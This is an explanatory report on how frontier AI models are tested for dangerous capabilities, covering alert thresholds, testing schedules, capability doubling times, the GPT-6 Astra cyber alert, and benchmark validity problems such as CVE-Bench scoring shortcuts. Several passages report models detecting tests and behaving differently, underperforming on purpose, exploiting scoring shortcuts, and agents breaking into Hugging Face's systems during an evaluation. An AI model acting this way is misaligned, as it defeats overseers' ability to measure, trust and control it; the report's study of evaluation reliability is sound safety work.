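# Standards for Evaluating Frontier AI Models and the Reliability of Early Warning

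## What early-warning evaluations are and what a standard for them covers

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. In training they pick up abilities that their developers did not plan, and people could misuse a few of those abilities to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The term covers the tasks in the test and how people run, score and interpret it. Developers and governments run early-warning evaluations to learn that a dangerous ability is coming while they still have time to prepare.

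The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or government judges that serious harm becomes possible and that new safeguards must be in place. An alert threshold is a lower test result that triggers closer study or preparation. Lead time is the period between the alert and when the dangerous capability is available to cause harm, and an alert that gives no lead time has very little use.

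### From model to decision

A warning can fail at any of several steps. Someone has to pick a model, test it, compare the result with the alert threshold, and make a decision. Suppose a developer worries that its models will soon let an untrained person break into a company's network. It builds fifty practice break-ins and sets the alert threshold at twenty solved. If the alert goes off, the developer will tighten its checks on users and its own security before it releases the model. The newest model can in fact solve thirty.

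The developer can miss this warning by testing last month's version of the model, or by testing a version trained to refuse such requests and mistaking refusal for inability. It can also choose the wrong test, such as a quiz on the history of computer viruses, on which a capable intruder might do badly. Even the right test can give the wrong result if the team allows only ten minutes per task and no software tools, and the model solves twelve tasks. If the model solves twenty-six but nobody wrote down the threshold in advance, reviewers may decide that the extra six were easy. The alert may also go off as planned but reach people who have no power to delay a release. These failures look the same from outside because in each case the model is released and nobody has prepared.

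Evaluators have met several of these problems in practice. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, so that they do not argue about them after seeing the results. Some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a report by more than a hundred experts. When a model does this, its test results no longer reliably show how it behaves in ordinary use, and choosing the threshold more carefully does not fix that.

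### Where the idea came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out most of this scheme. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups. They defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They proposed that developers study weaker models before a large training run, look for early warning signs in them, try to forecast what the larger model would do, and test again at intervals during training. Developers would use the results in a risk assessment, which would inform or bind decisions about training, release and security.

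They acknowledged three weaknesses. Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so the smaller model may show no sign of them. Others can go unnoticed for a long time. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step improved its performance considerably. Finally, people may trust a reassuring result too much. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), published the same year, argued that evaluators were too few and not independent enough, and proposed an international body to coordinate testing and produce standards.

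OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an attempt to build such an alarm, which the company called a "tripwire". OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised mean accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 100 participants the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also had no settled view of how big an increase would be dangerous, so it had no firm threshold for an alert.

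The finding concerned GPT-4 and was soon out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. OpenAI has also written that it does not think it acceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack occurs before deciding how strong safeguards should be, which is the basic argument for early warning.

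At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies publicly committed to this idea. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close its models are to them, and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. In extreme cases, the company promises not to develop or release the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. The UK government announced that 27 nations also agreed at the summit to work on shared thresholds.

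### The main kinds of evaluation

Developers use different evaluation methods and different names for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* to help reduce these differences. Four kinds of test recur under different names. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, explains how each works.

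A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. Software usually scores the answers, often by having another language model apply a rubric written by experts. The institute estimates that it can complete such tests within a few days, but they do not resemble real use, and it warns against making strong claims based on them alone. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models all score near the top, and evaluators can then no longer use it to tell those models apart.

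An agent task gives the model tools and a job with many steps. Evaluators connect the model to software, called scaffolding, that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must find text hidden in a target computer system. This is easy to score because the model either finds the text or does not.

In red-teaming, experts probe the model by hand. They may walk it through the known steps of a crime, or start with an open goal and see how far it gets. This gives a deeper view of the model than a benchmark does, but it takes far more human effort and so covers fewer areas. The institute usually tests each scenario only once, which gives little evidence of how often a result would recur. "Red-teaming" can also mean attacking a model's safeguards, so readers of a red-team report should check which kind the team did.

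A human uplift study, such as OpenAI's biology experiment, measures whether people do better at a task with the model than without it. Of all the evaluations, these studies come closest to measuring whether a model would help someone cause serious harm, but they are also the most expensive and take the longest. They still can't test this directly, because it would be unethical to let an amateur try to build a weapon. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, some as simple as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. The AI Security Institute uses uplift studies partly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and can then check for that level with cheaper automated tests.

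### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it could do if someone wanted it to, and its propensity is how likely it is to behave in a given way. For example, a model may be able to write working attack code but almost never do so unprompted. Early warning of misuse depends mainly on capability, since the user supplies the intent. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself.

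*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately measures how much hazardous knowledge a model has, how well it resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are. Measuring only knowledge can overstate the risk, because the model may refuse to share what it has learned. A model that refuses most requests may still give usable help on the rest, so the refusal rate alone can understate the risk. The harm score is also insufficient alone, because it covers only the requests the model answered.

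For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capability, before safeguards are added, from tests of the safeguards afterwards. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) gives an example where the difference mattered. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply with a little further training. The result described the model as Meta released it, but was a poor guide to what the model could do after users modified it.

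### How a test goes wrong

A test gives a false negative when it misses a dangerous capability that a model has, and a false positive when it indicates a dangerous capability that the model lacks. Sensitivity is the probability that a test detects a dangerous capability when it is present, so a test with a sensitivity of 80% misses, on average, one in five models that have it.

Scientists usually guard more against false positives than false negatives, but OpenAI argued that for a tripwire, false negatives may do far more harm. This choice affected the result of its own study. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, but it would have been if the researchers had looked only at total accuracy without that correction. False negatives can also prevent further testing. The AI Security Institute piloted a system in which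 worrying results from quick tests trigger slower, deeper ones, so if a quick test misses a problem, the deeper test that would have caught it may never be run.

A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading results as lower bounds: the model can do at least this much. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turn that into mathematics. They place danger on a single scale and take as the result the highest level that any test detects. In the simplest version the tests are equally good at every level, with a detection rate k. If a model has passed a threshold by a distance d, the chance that the tests have noticed is

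1 − exp(−k × d).

With k set at 1, that chance is zero at the crossing, 39% half a unit later, 63% after one unit and 95% after three. Detection always lags the capability in this model, which is a good reason to set the alert threshold lower. Better tests shorten the delay, and doubling k halves the distance needed to reach any given chance of detection. The model rests on strong assumptions. Real dangers do not line up on one scale, the model leaves no room for false positives, and Bova and colleagues concede that the detection rates would be hard to estimate. The model is best read as an explanation of why weak tests produce late warnings, not as a forecast of how late they will be.

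Several other terms describe whether a result can be trusted. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure; the quiz on computer viruses has almost none. Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in method, such as the wording of the questions. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. A result is reproducible if another team with the same data, code and conditions gets the same answer. Reproducibility can't be taken for granted; Paskov and colleagues cite a well-known science benchmark that gave noticeably different scores over ten runs.

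Models are hard to compare fairly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates how evaluators mark answers from how they obtain them. Evaluators should always mark every model by the same rules. But one model may need different instructions from another to show its best work, so identical instructions can make the comparison less fair. Anyone standardising these tests has to decide which parts to keep the same for every model.

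### What a standard can fix

A standard is a documented, shared specification of how to do something. A standard for early-warning evaluations can specify five separable things. This is how they would look in the break-in case.

| What the standard fixes | In the break-in case |
|---|---|
| The test | The fifty tasks, and the grounds for thinking that they resemble real networks |
| How evaluators run it | Which version of the model, with what tools, time and number of attempts |
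| How they report it | The score and its uncertainty, and whether safeguards were on |
| The threshold that triggers action | Twenty solved, and the steps that must follow |
| Who checks | An outside evaluator that repeats the runs or inspects the records |

Few documents cover all five. The Seoul commitments require a threshold but don't specify the test. The Network's guidance helps evaluators choose and run tests but leaves interpreting the results out of scope. Checking also requires deciding who must submit to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cautions that proxies for deciding this can fail, such as the amount of initial training a model received. So when a company reports that it follows a standard, it helps to ask which of the five parts that includes.

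Documents on evaluation differ in how binding they are, as well as in what they say. Guidance is advice that organisations may ignore. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft of such guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, which wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A consensus technical standard is negotiated by the members of a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, and it stays voluntary until a law or contract requires it. A code of practice spells out how companies can meet a broader duty. Under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, for instance, evaluations should show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Law imposes the duty itself, with penalties, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models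 to evaluate them.

The same test can appear under any of these. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, says that countries could share standardised evaluations while some require them and others leave them optional. Requiring a test does not make it more accurate. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe, and Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back the methods they are meant to improve.

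It is unclear whether developers and governments can agree on enough of these five parts in time for shared rules to catch dangerous capabilities that each developer's own tests would miss. A common standard built around a poor test could also cause them all to miss the same danger.

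## Setting the alert threshold and the testing schedule

To set an alert threshold, a developer works backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. It starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to cause serious harm and how. From this it derives the capability threshold, then an easier ability that should appear before it, and finally the test result that will count as an alert.

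### Working back from the harm

The developer that worries about break-ins has a threat model in which a criminal with little training wants to shut down a company's network. Security experts list what the attack requires and mark the step at which untrained people now fail, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a bottleneck. In this example, the bottleneck is finding a route through the network once inside. The developer decides that a model removes the bottleneck if it can complete, unaided, an intrusion that would take a human expert forty hours, and it makes this the capability threshold.

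A developer would have no lead time if it waited until a model could carry out a forty-hour intrusion, so developers look for a precursor, an ability that should appear earlier. Shorter intrusions are the obvious choice, since a model that fails at eight-hour intrusions will probably fail at forty-hour ones. The alert threshold is a score on the precursor test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe. These levels mark a lesser danger that is already present, so they differ from alert thresholds, which mark the approach of a greater one.

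Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. The thresholds may be based on expert judgement as well as test scores. When a model reaches one, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level, consults internal and external experts, and draws up a response plan, which usually means tighter security and safeguards on use. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets a company under pressure to release a model change a threshold the model has already reached, and the framework gives no figures that outsiders could use to check the change.

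The company's first critical level for AI research is awkward for early warning because a model reaches it only after people have used the model to speed up AI development and progress has already accelerated substantially. A useful alert therefore has to be based on earlier evidence.

### When to run the tests

The threat model also affects when developers need to test. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that people with few resources can misuse a model on a large scale only once it is widely available, so developers can test for this close to release. Dangers that exist before release call for earlier tests. A model might take unexpected actions during training or deceive its testers, and a hostile state might steal it. In the break-in case, tests for misuse by an untrained criminal can wait until the weeks before launch, but tests for misuse by a foreign intelligence service must come earlier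 because it might copy the model from the company's servers.

Full assessments are too slow to run on every version, so some developers track what the Forum calls leading indicators. These are automated measures that need few resources and are taken during training, such as benchmark scores or how well the model predicts text. The developer compares the model's improvement on them with the usual improvement between earlier models. If the improvement is ordinary, the developer keeps to the normal testing schedule. If it is much larger, the developer investigates at once and may tighten security for the rest of training. The Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from gains on particular benchmarks, so a jump justifies closer testing but is a poor guide to what the model can do. An unexpectedly low score is also worth investigating, because the test may be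 faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Some developers design tests with graded difficulty or partial credit, which could matter a great deal in the break-in case. A model that completes nine of the ten stages of every practice intrusion scores zero if evaluators count only complete successes, and the next version may then appear to have gained the ability suddenly.

Automated benchmarks take only days. Testing whether a model removes a bottleneck takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying, according to the Forum's account of its members' practice in April 2025. The Forum suggests simulating a large part of an attack periodically rather than for every model.

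These are durations, and a schedule also needs an interval between tests. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its "early warning evaluations", it promised to run them often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. Under the current framework, the company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and again for a later version if the gain in ability could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. The interval between full assessments therefore depends on how often the company trains and releases models.

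A new model name is a poor trigger for testing, because capabilities can change between versions that share a name. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. A developer that tested only the first version would have missed this change.

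### How far below the danger level to set the alert

Google DeepMind's definition of an alert threshold implies a margin that depends on how often the developer tests and how fast models improve. The calculation below is an illustration, not a rule that any developer actually uses.

Consider the worst case, in which a model falls just short of the alert threshold on the day of a test. The developer does not test again for t months. The alert then goes off, and the response takes another r months, including the time to run the test, interpret it, make a decision and put safeguards in place. If ability doubles every d months, then by the time the safeguards are ready it has grown by a factor of

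2^((t + r) / d).

The alert must sit below the danger level by at least this factor. Evaluators also rarely draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. If the true ability may be a times the measured one, the alert has to be lower by that factor as well:

margin = a × 2^((t + r) / d).

Suppose the developer tests every three months, needs two months to respond, and allows for the model's true ability being twice the measured one. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, in the five months before the safeguards are ready. Multiplying by the allowance of 2 gives a margin of about 4.8. If ability doubles every 89 days, the margin is about 6.5. The alert thresholds below assume a danger level of forty-hour intrusions.

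| Doubling time | Margin | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.1 | 13 hours |
| 4.7 months | 4.2 | 9.6 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 8.4 hours |
| 89 days | 6.5 | 6.1 hours |
| 2 months | 11.3 | 3.5 hours |

The developer has little control over the doubling time, but it can test more often and prepare its safeguards in advance. With a four-month doubling time, monthly tests would cut the margin from 4.8 to 3.4. However, if the evaluators had in fact drawn out the model's full ability, the 4.8 margin would set off the alert six to nine months before the danger arrived, and the developer would pay for safeguards well before it needed them.

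The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly at a known rate, that the allowance for under-elicitation is right, and that the precursor and the dangerous ability lie on one scale. Doubling a score on that scale must also represent a doubling of ability. The number of practice break-ins solved is unsuitable, because a model that solves twenty out of fifty does not have half the ability of one that solves forty. Task length is a better measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research non-profit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time.

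Even task length is an imperfect scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two and thirty minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with that logarithm. A model's horizon therefore grows from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fivefold margin would give little time if it fell between two and thirty minutes. The thresholds in the table avoid this problem because they are all several hours long.

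Deciding how many hours count as dangerous is harder. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about as much as five months of growth at a four-month doubling time, so an error in the human baselines could use up the whole growth allowance.

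### How well the smooth-growth assumption has held

The best public test of this assumption is AISI's record of models' cyber ability. AISI gives models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting security weaknesses. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculated the task length at which each leading model succeeds 80% of the time and fitted an exponential curve to the results.

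In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also gave this figure. By February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

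The first revision alone would have made the alert too late in the worked example. A developer that assumed a doubling time of eight months would have chosen a margin of 3.1 and expected five months between a narrow miss and the danger level. With a true doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have had 2.9 months. The model would have become dangerous at about the time of the next quarterly test, leaving no time for the two-month response.

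AISI's estimate of 4.7 months has several weaknesses. It rests on few models, although leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so AISI could not determine the upper limit of their ability. AISI also capped how much text a model could process and produce on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

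AISI's later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months building the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reported that the British AI minister said the test had been expected to remain unsolved until the following year.

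This is good evidence that AISI expected progress to be too slow, but weaker evidence that underlying growth was uneven, because even steady improvement can take a model from never solving a task to always solving it. The result is also little evidence of how AI would perform against defended companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that the models' safeguards were off and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

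Estimates of the doubling time in other tests also vary. METR long put it at about seven months for software tasks. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the same update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. AISI estimated 4.2 months from METR's data at an 80% success rate, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time for offensive cyber tasks of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

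These estimates cover different periods, tasks and success rates, so they do not all contradict one another, but a developer still has to choose one. In the worked example, a doubling time of 5.7 months gives a margin of 3.7, and one of 89 days gives a margin of 6.5. If a late alert does more harm than an early one, the developer should use the shortest doubling time it finds credible for the ability in question and revisit it after each round of tests. Under Google DeepMind's framework, for example, the company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer.

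Newer findings support an even shorter testing interval. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but was very unsure of that share. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate real improvement. If task length also grew twice as fast, a four-month doubling time would become two months and the margin would rise from 4.8 to 11.3.

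The acceleration is clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. A government that estimates the doubling time from released models may therefore be using an outdated figure. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

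Some people doubt that the benchmarks reflect real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at that modest success rate had at least doubled in seven months. This is compatible with a doubling time of four months but does not establish one.

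Naam's objection is strong against forecasts that AI will soon do research without supervision, because that work has to be reliable. It is weaker in the break-in case, because a criminal who can easily try again may need only one success in ten attempts.

### The alert for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how an alert can work without a numerical margin. The company sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal.

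On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of its agent applications for risky actions.

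The further evidence came over the next few weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from twenty serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it also found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer it ran on.

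OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 28 days after the alert (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In that time it tested its protections against misuse and decided to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities. If it had waited for confirmation before acting, it would have had only two days. Some of the delay should not be credited to the alert, because OpenAI had also paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July.

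The 28 days were lead time only for dangers that depend on release. The alert probably gave no lead time against theft of the model or harmful actions by the model inside the company, because Astra probably had the ability by the time the alert went off. An alert on an earlier model might have given some. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, about six months before it raised the possibility of Critical, and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after that. The High threshold therefore worked as an early alert for Critical, though nobody could have known in February how long the gap would be.

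"Cannot rule out" is a useful rule when tests are too weak to be conclusive, because doubt leads to more protection. But it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. OpenAI itself decided how much doubt was enough, and later that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

### What a capability-based alert assumes

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list ten assumptions behind this kind of safety plan, three about testing existing models and seven about forecasting future ones. They ask whether evaluators could justify each assumption, and often reach different answers for misuse by people than for harm by a model acting on its own.

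| Assumption | Misuse by people | Models acting on their own |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing models** | | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps | Much harder |
| A model that fails the test tasks would fail the dangerous task | Perhaps, with expert knowledge | No clear way |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps, with versions that lack safety training | No clear way |
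| **Future models** | | |
| Evaluators have considered the threats from the next models | Not yet | Not feasible |
| The test tasks measure the precursor | Perhaps | No clear way |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursor in full | Perhaps | No clear way |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor | Not at present | Not at present |
| The gap between the two is long enough to act in | No | No |
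| Evaluators track everything that increases ability | May be feasible | May be feasible |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record | No track record |

An outside evaluator can check some of these today. If the developer reports honestly, the evaluator can inspect its records of computing power, data and training methods to see whether the developer is tracking what makes its models more capable. The evaluator can also give a model more time and better tools and see whether its score rises. If it does, the first team had not drawn out the model's full ability, but if the score stays flat, a better method may still exist.

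Evaluators can only check afterwards in what order abilities appeared and how long the gap between them was. Among AISI's simulated networks, a model completed the weakly defended one in April 2026, months before any model solved Zero Energy. This does not prove that the easier ability had to come first, or that the next gap will be as long. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities might result from the same underlying improvement and appear together.

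No test can show that a list of threats is complete, because a model may find one that nobody listed. In Zero Energy, the models found ways to break in that AISI had not deliberately created. A developer that had tested only for the routes its own experts knew about might have concluded that its model could not break in.

Barnett and Thiergart found in 2024 that forecasts lacked a track record, and AISI's cyber trend is the beginning of one. AISI fitted the curve to past results and did not offer it as a prediction, but anyone who had used it to forecast would have underestimated the pace of progress twice in about six months.

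Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They judge that some of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so enforcing this rule strictly would stop frontier development now. Many developers and governments would reject it for that reason, but they could still adopt the published list and state what would show each assumption to be false. The developer in the break-in case might write that it expects no model to complete forty-hour intrusions before it can complete eight-hour ones, and that it expects task length to double no faster than every 89 days. If the next quarterly test shows faster growth, the developer has to lower its alert threshold or test more often.

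## Choosing a test that measures the dangerous capability

The developer in the break-in example has an alert threshold and needs a test that can trigger it. Many published benchmarks cover cybersecurity, but a score on one may poorly predict whether a criminal could use the model to shut down a company's network. Before relying on a benchmark, evaluators should define the ability they care about, inspect the tasks and scoring, check the range of difficulty, find out how well people do on it, and check whether the answers could have been in the models' training data.

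### Taking a cyber benchmark through the steps

CVE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can exploit real security flaws in websites. The agent passes a task if it achieves one of several set goals, such as putting the site out of service. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tried out a checklist for agent benchmarks on CVE-Bench, which was still in development.

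In the developer's threat model, the bottleneck is finding a route through the network once inside, but CVE-Bench mostly measures getting in. A model's score could therefore overstate or understate how much it would help the criminal with that step. The developer could use CVE-Bench to track attacks on websites, but it should base the alert on a test of movement through a simulated network, such as one of AISI's.

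If the developer keeps CVE-Bench for that narrower purpose, it should inspect the tasks and the scoring. Zhu and colleagues separate two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scoring software records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

CVE-Bench had problems with both its scoring and its task design. For one type of attack, the scoring software looked for a certain command in the website's records, but the command could appear there without having run. This inflated agents' measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, the agent was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could contact the server directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this task every time in trial runs. Success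 rates fell by 10% once the researchers closed the shortcut.

Trial runs can find such faults with little effort. If agents consistently fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, the hard tasks may have a shortcut. The checklist also recommends writing a program that carries out the known solution to each task, which shows that the task can be solved and that the scoring software accepts the solution.

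A test can only measure changes in capability within its range of difficulty. If the alert threshold is 8.4 hours of expert work and the danger level is 40 hours, the developer needs plenty of tasks on either side of 8.4 hours and some close to 40. If experts can exploit every flaw within an hour, models will reach the top score long before the alert is due. But if every task takes experts weeks, all models will score zero until one is already dangerous.

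The developer can get this scale of difficulty by timing experts on the tasks. The developer also needs to know how well untrained people do with only a search engine, since a model adds little danger if it solves only what they could solve anyway. Both baselines are expensive, and many benchmarks lack them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies the same checklist to its own benchmark of scientific research tasks, names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

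The last check is for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test's questions or answers. CVE-Bench is exposed to this because it uses real flaws that people have described publicly. The developer can compare a model's scores on flaws published before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the older flaws, and they are no easier, it has probably memorised some of them.

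### How well existing benchmarks hold up

Most benchmarks would fail at least one of these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. The review started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 experts then selected and assessed the final set.

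| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even the first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly half of the definitions are of concepts that experts define differently, such as "harmlessness". Choosing tasks for convenience causes a subtler problem. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. A cyber test made from student competitions could have the same weakness if the organisers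 choose puzzles that fit into an afternoon.

The review covers mainstream academic conferences, so it leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, including many of developers' tests for dangerous abilities. Its percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark whose creators gave no evidence of validity may still be valid, but a developer that adopts it has to find the evidence itself.

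One way to check whether a test measures the dangerous capability is to compare its results with those of other tests. Scores on a test of network intrusion should correlate closely with scores on other intrusion tests (convergent validity) and less closely with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models, because a model that is better at one task is often better at many others.

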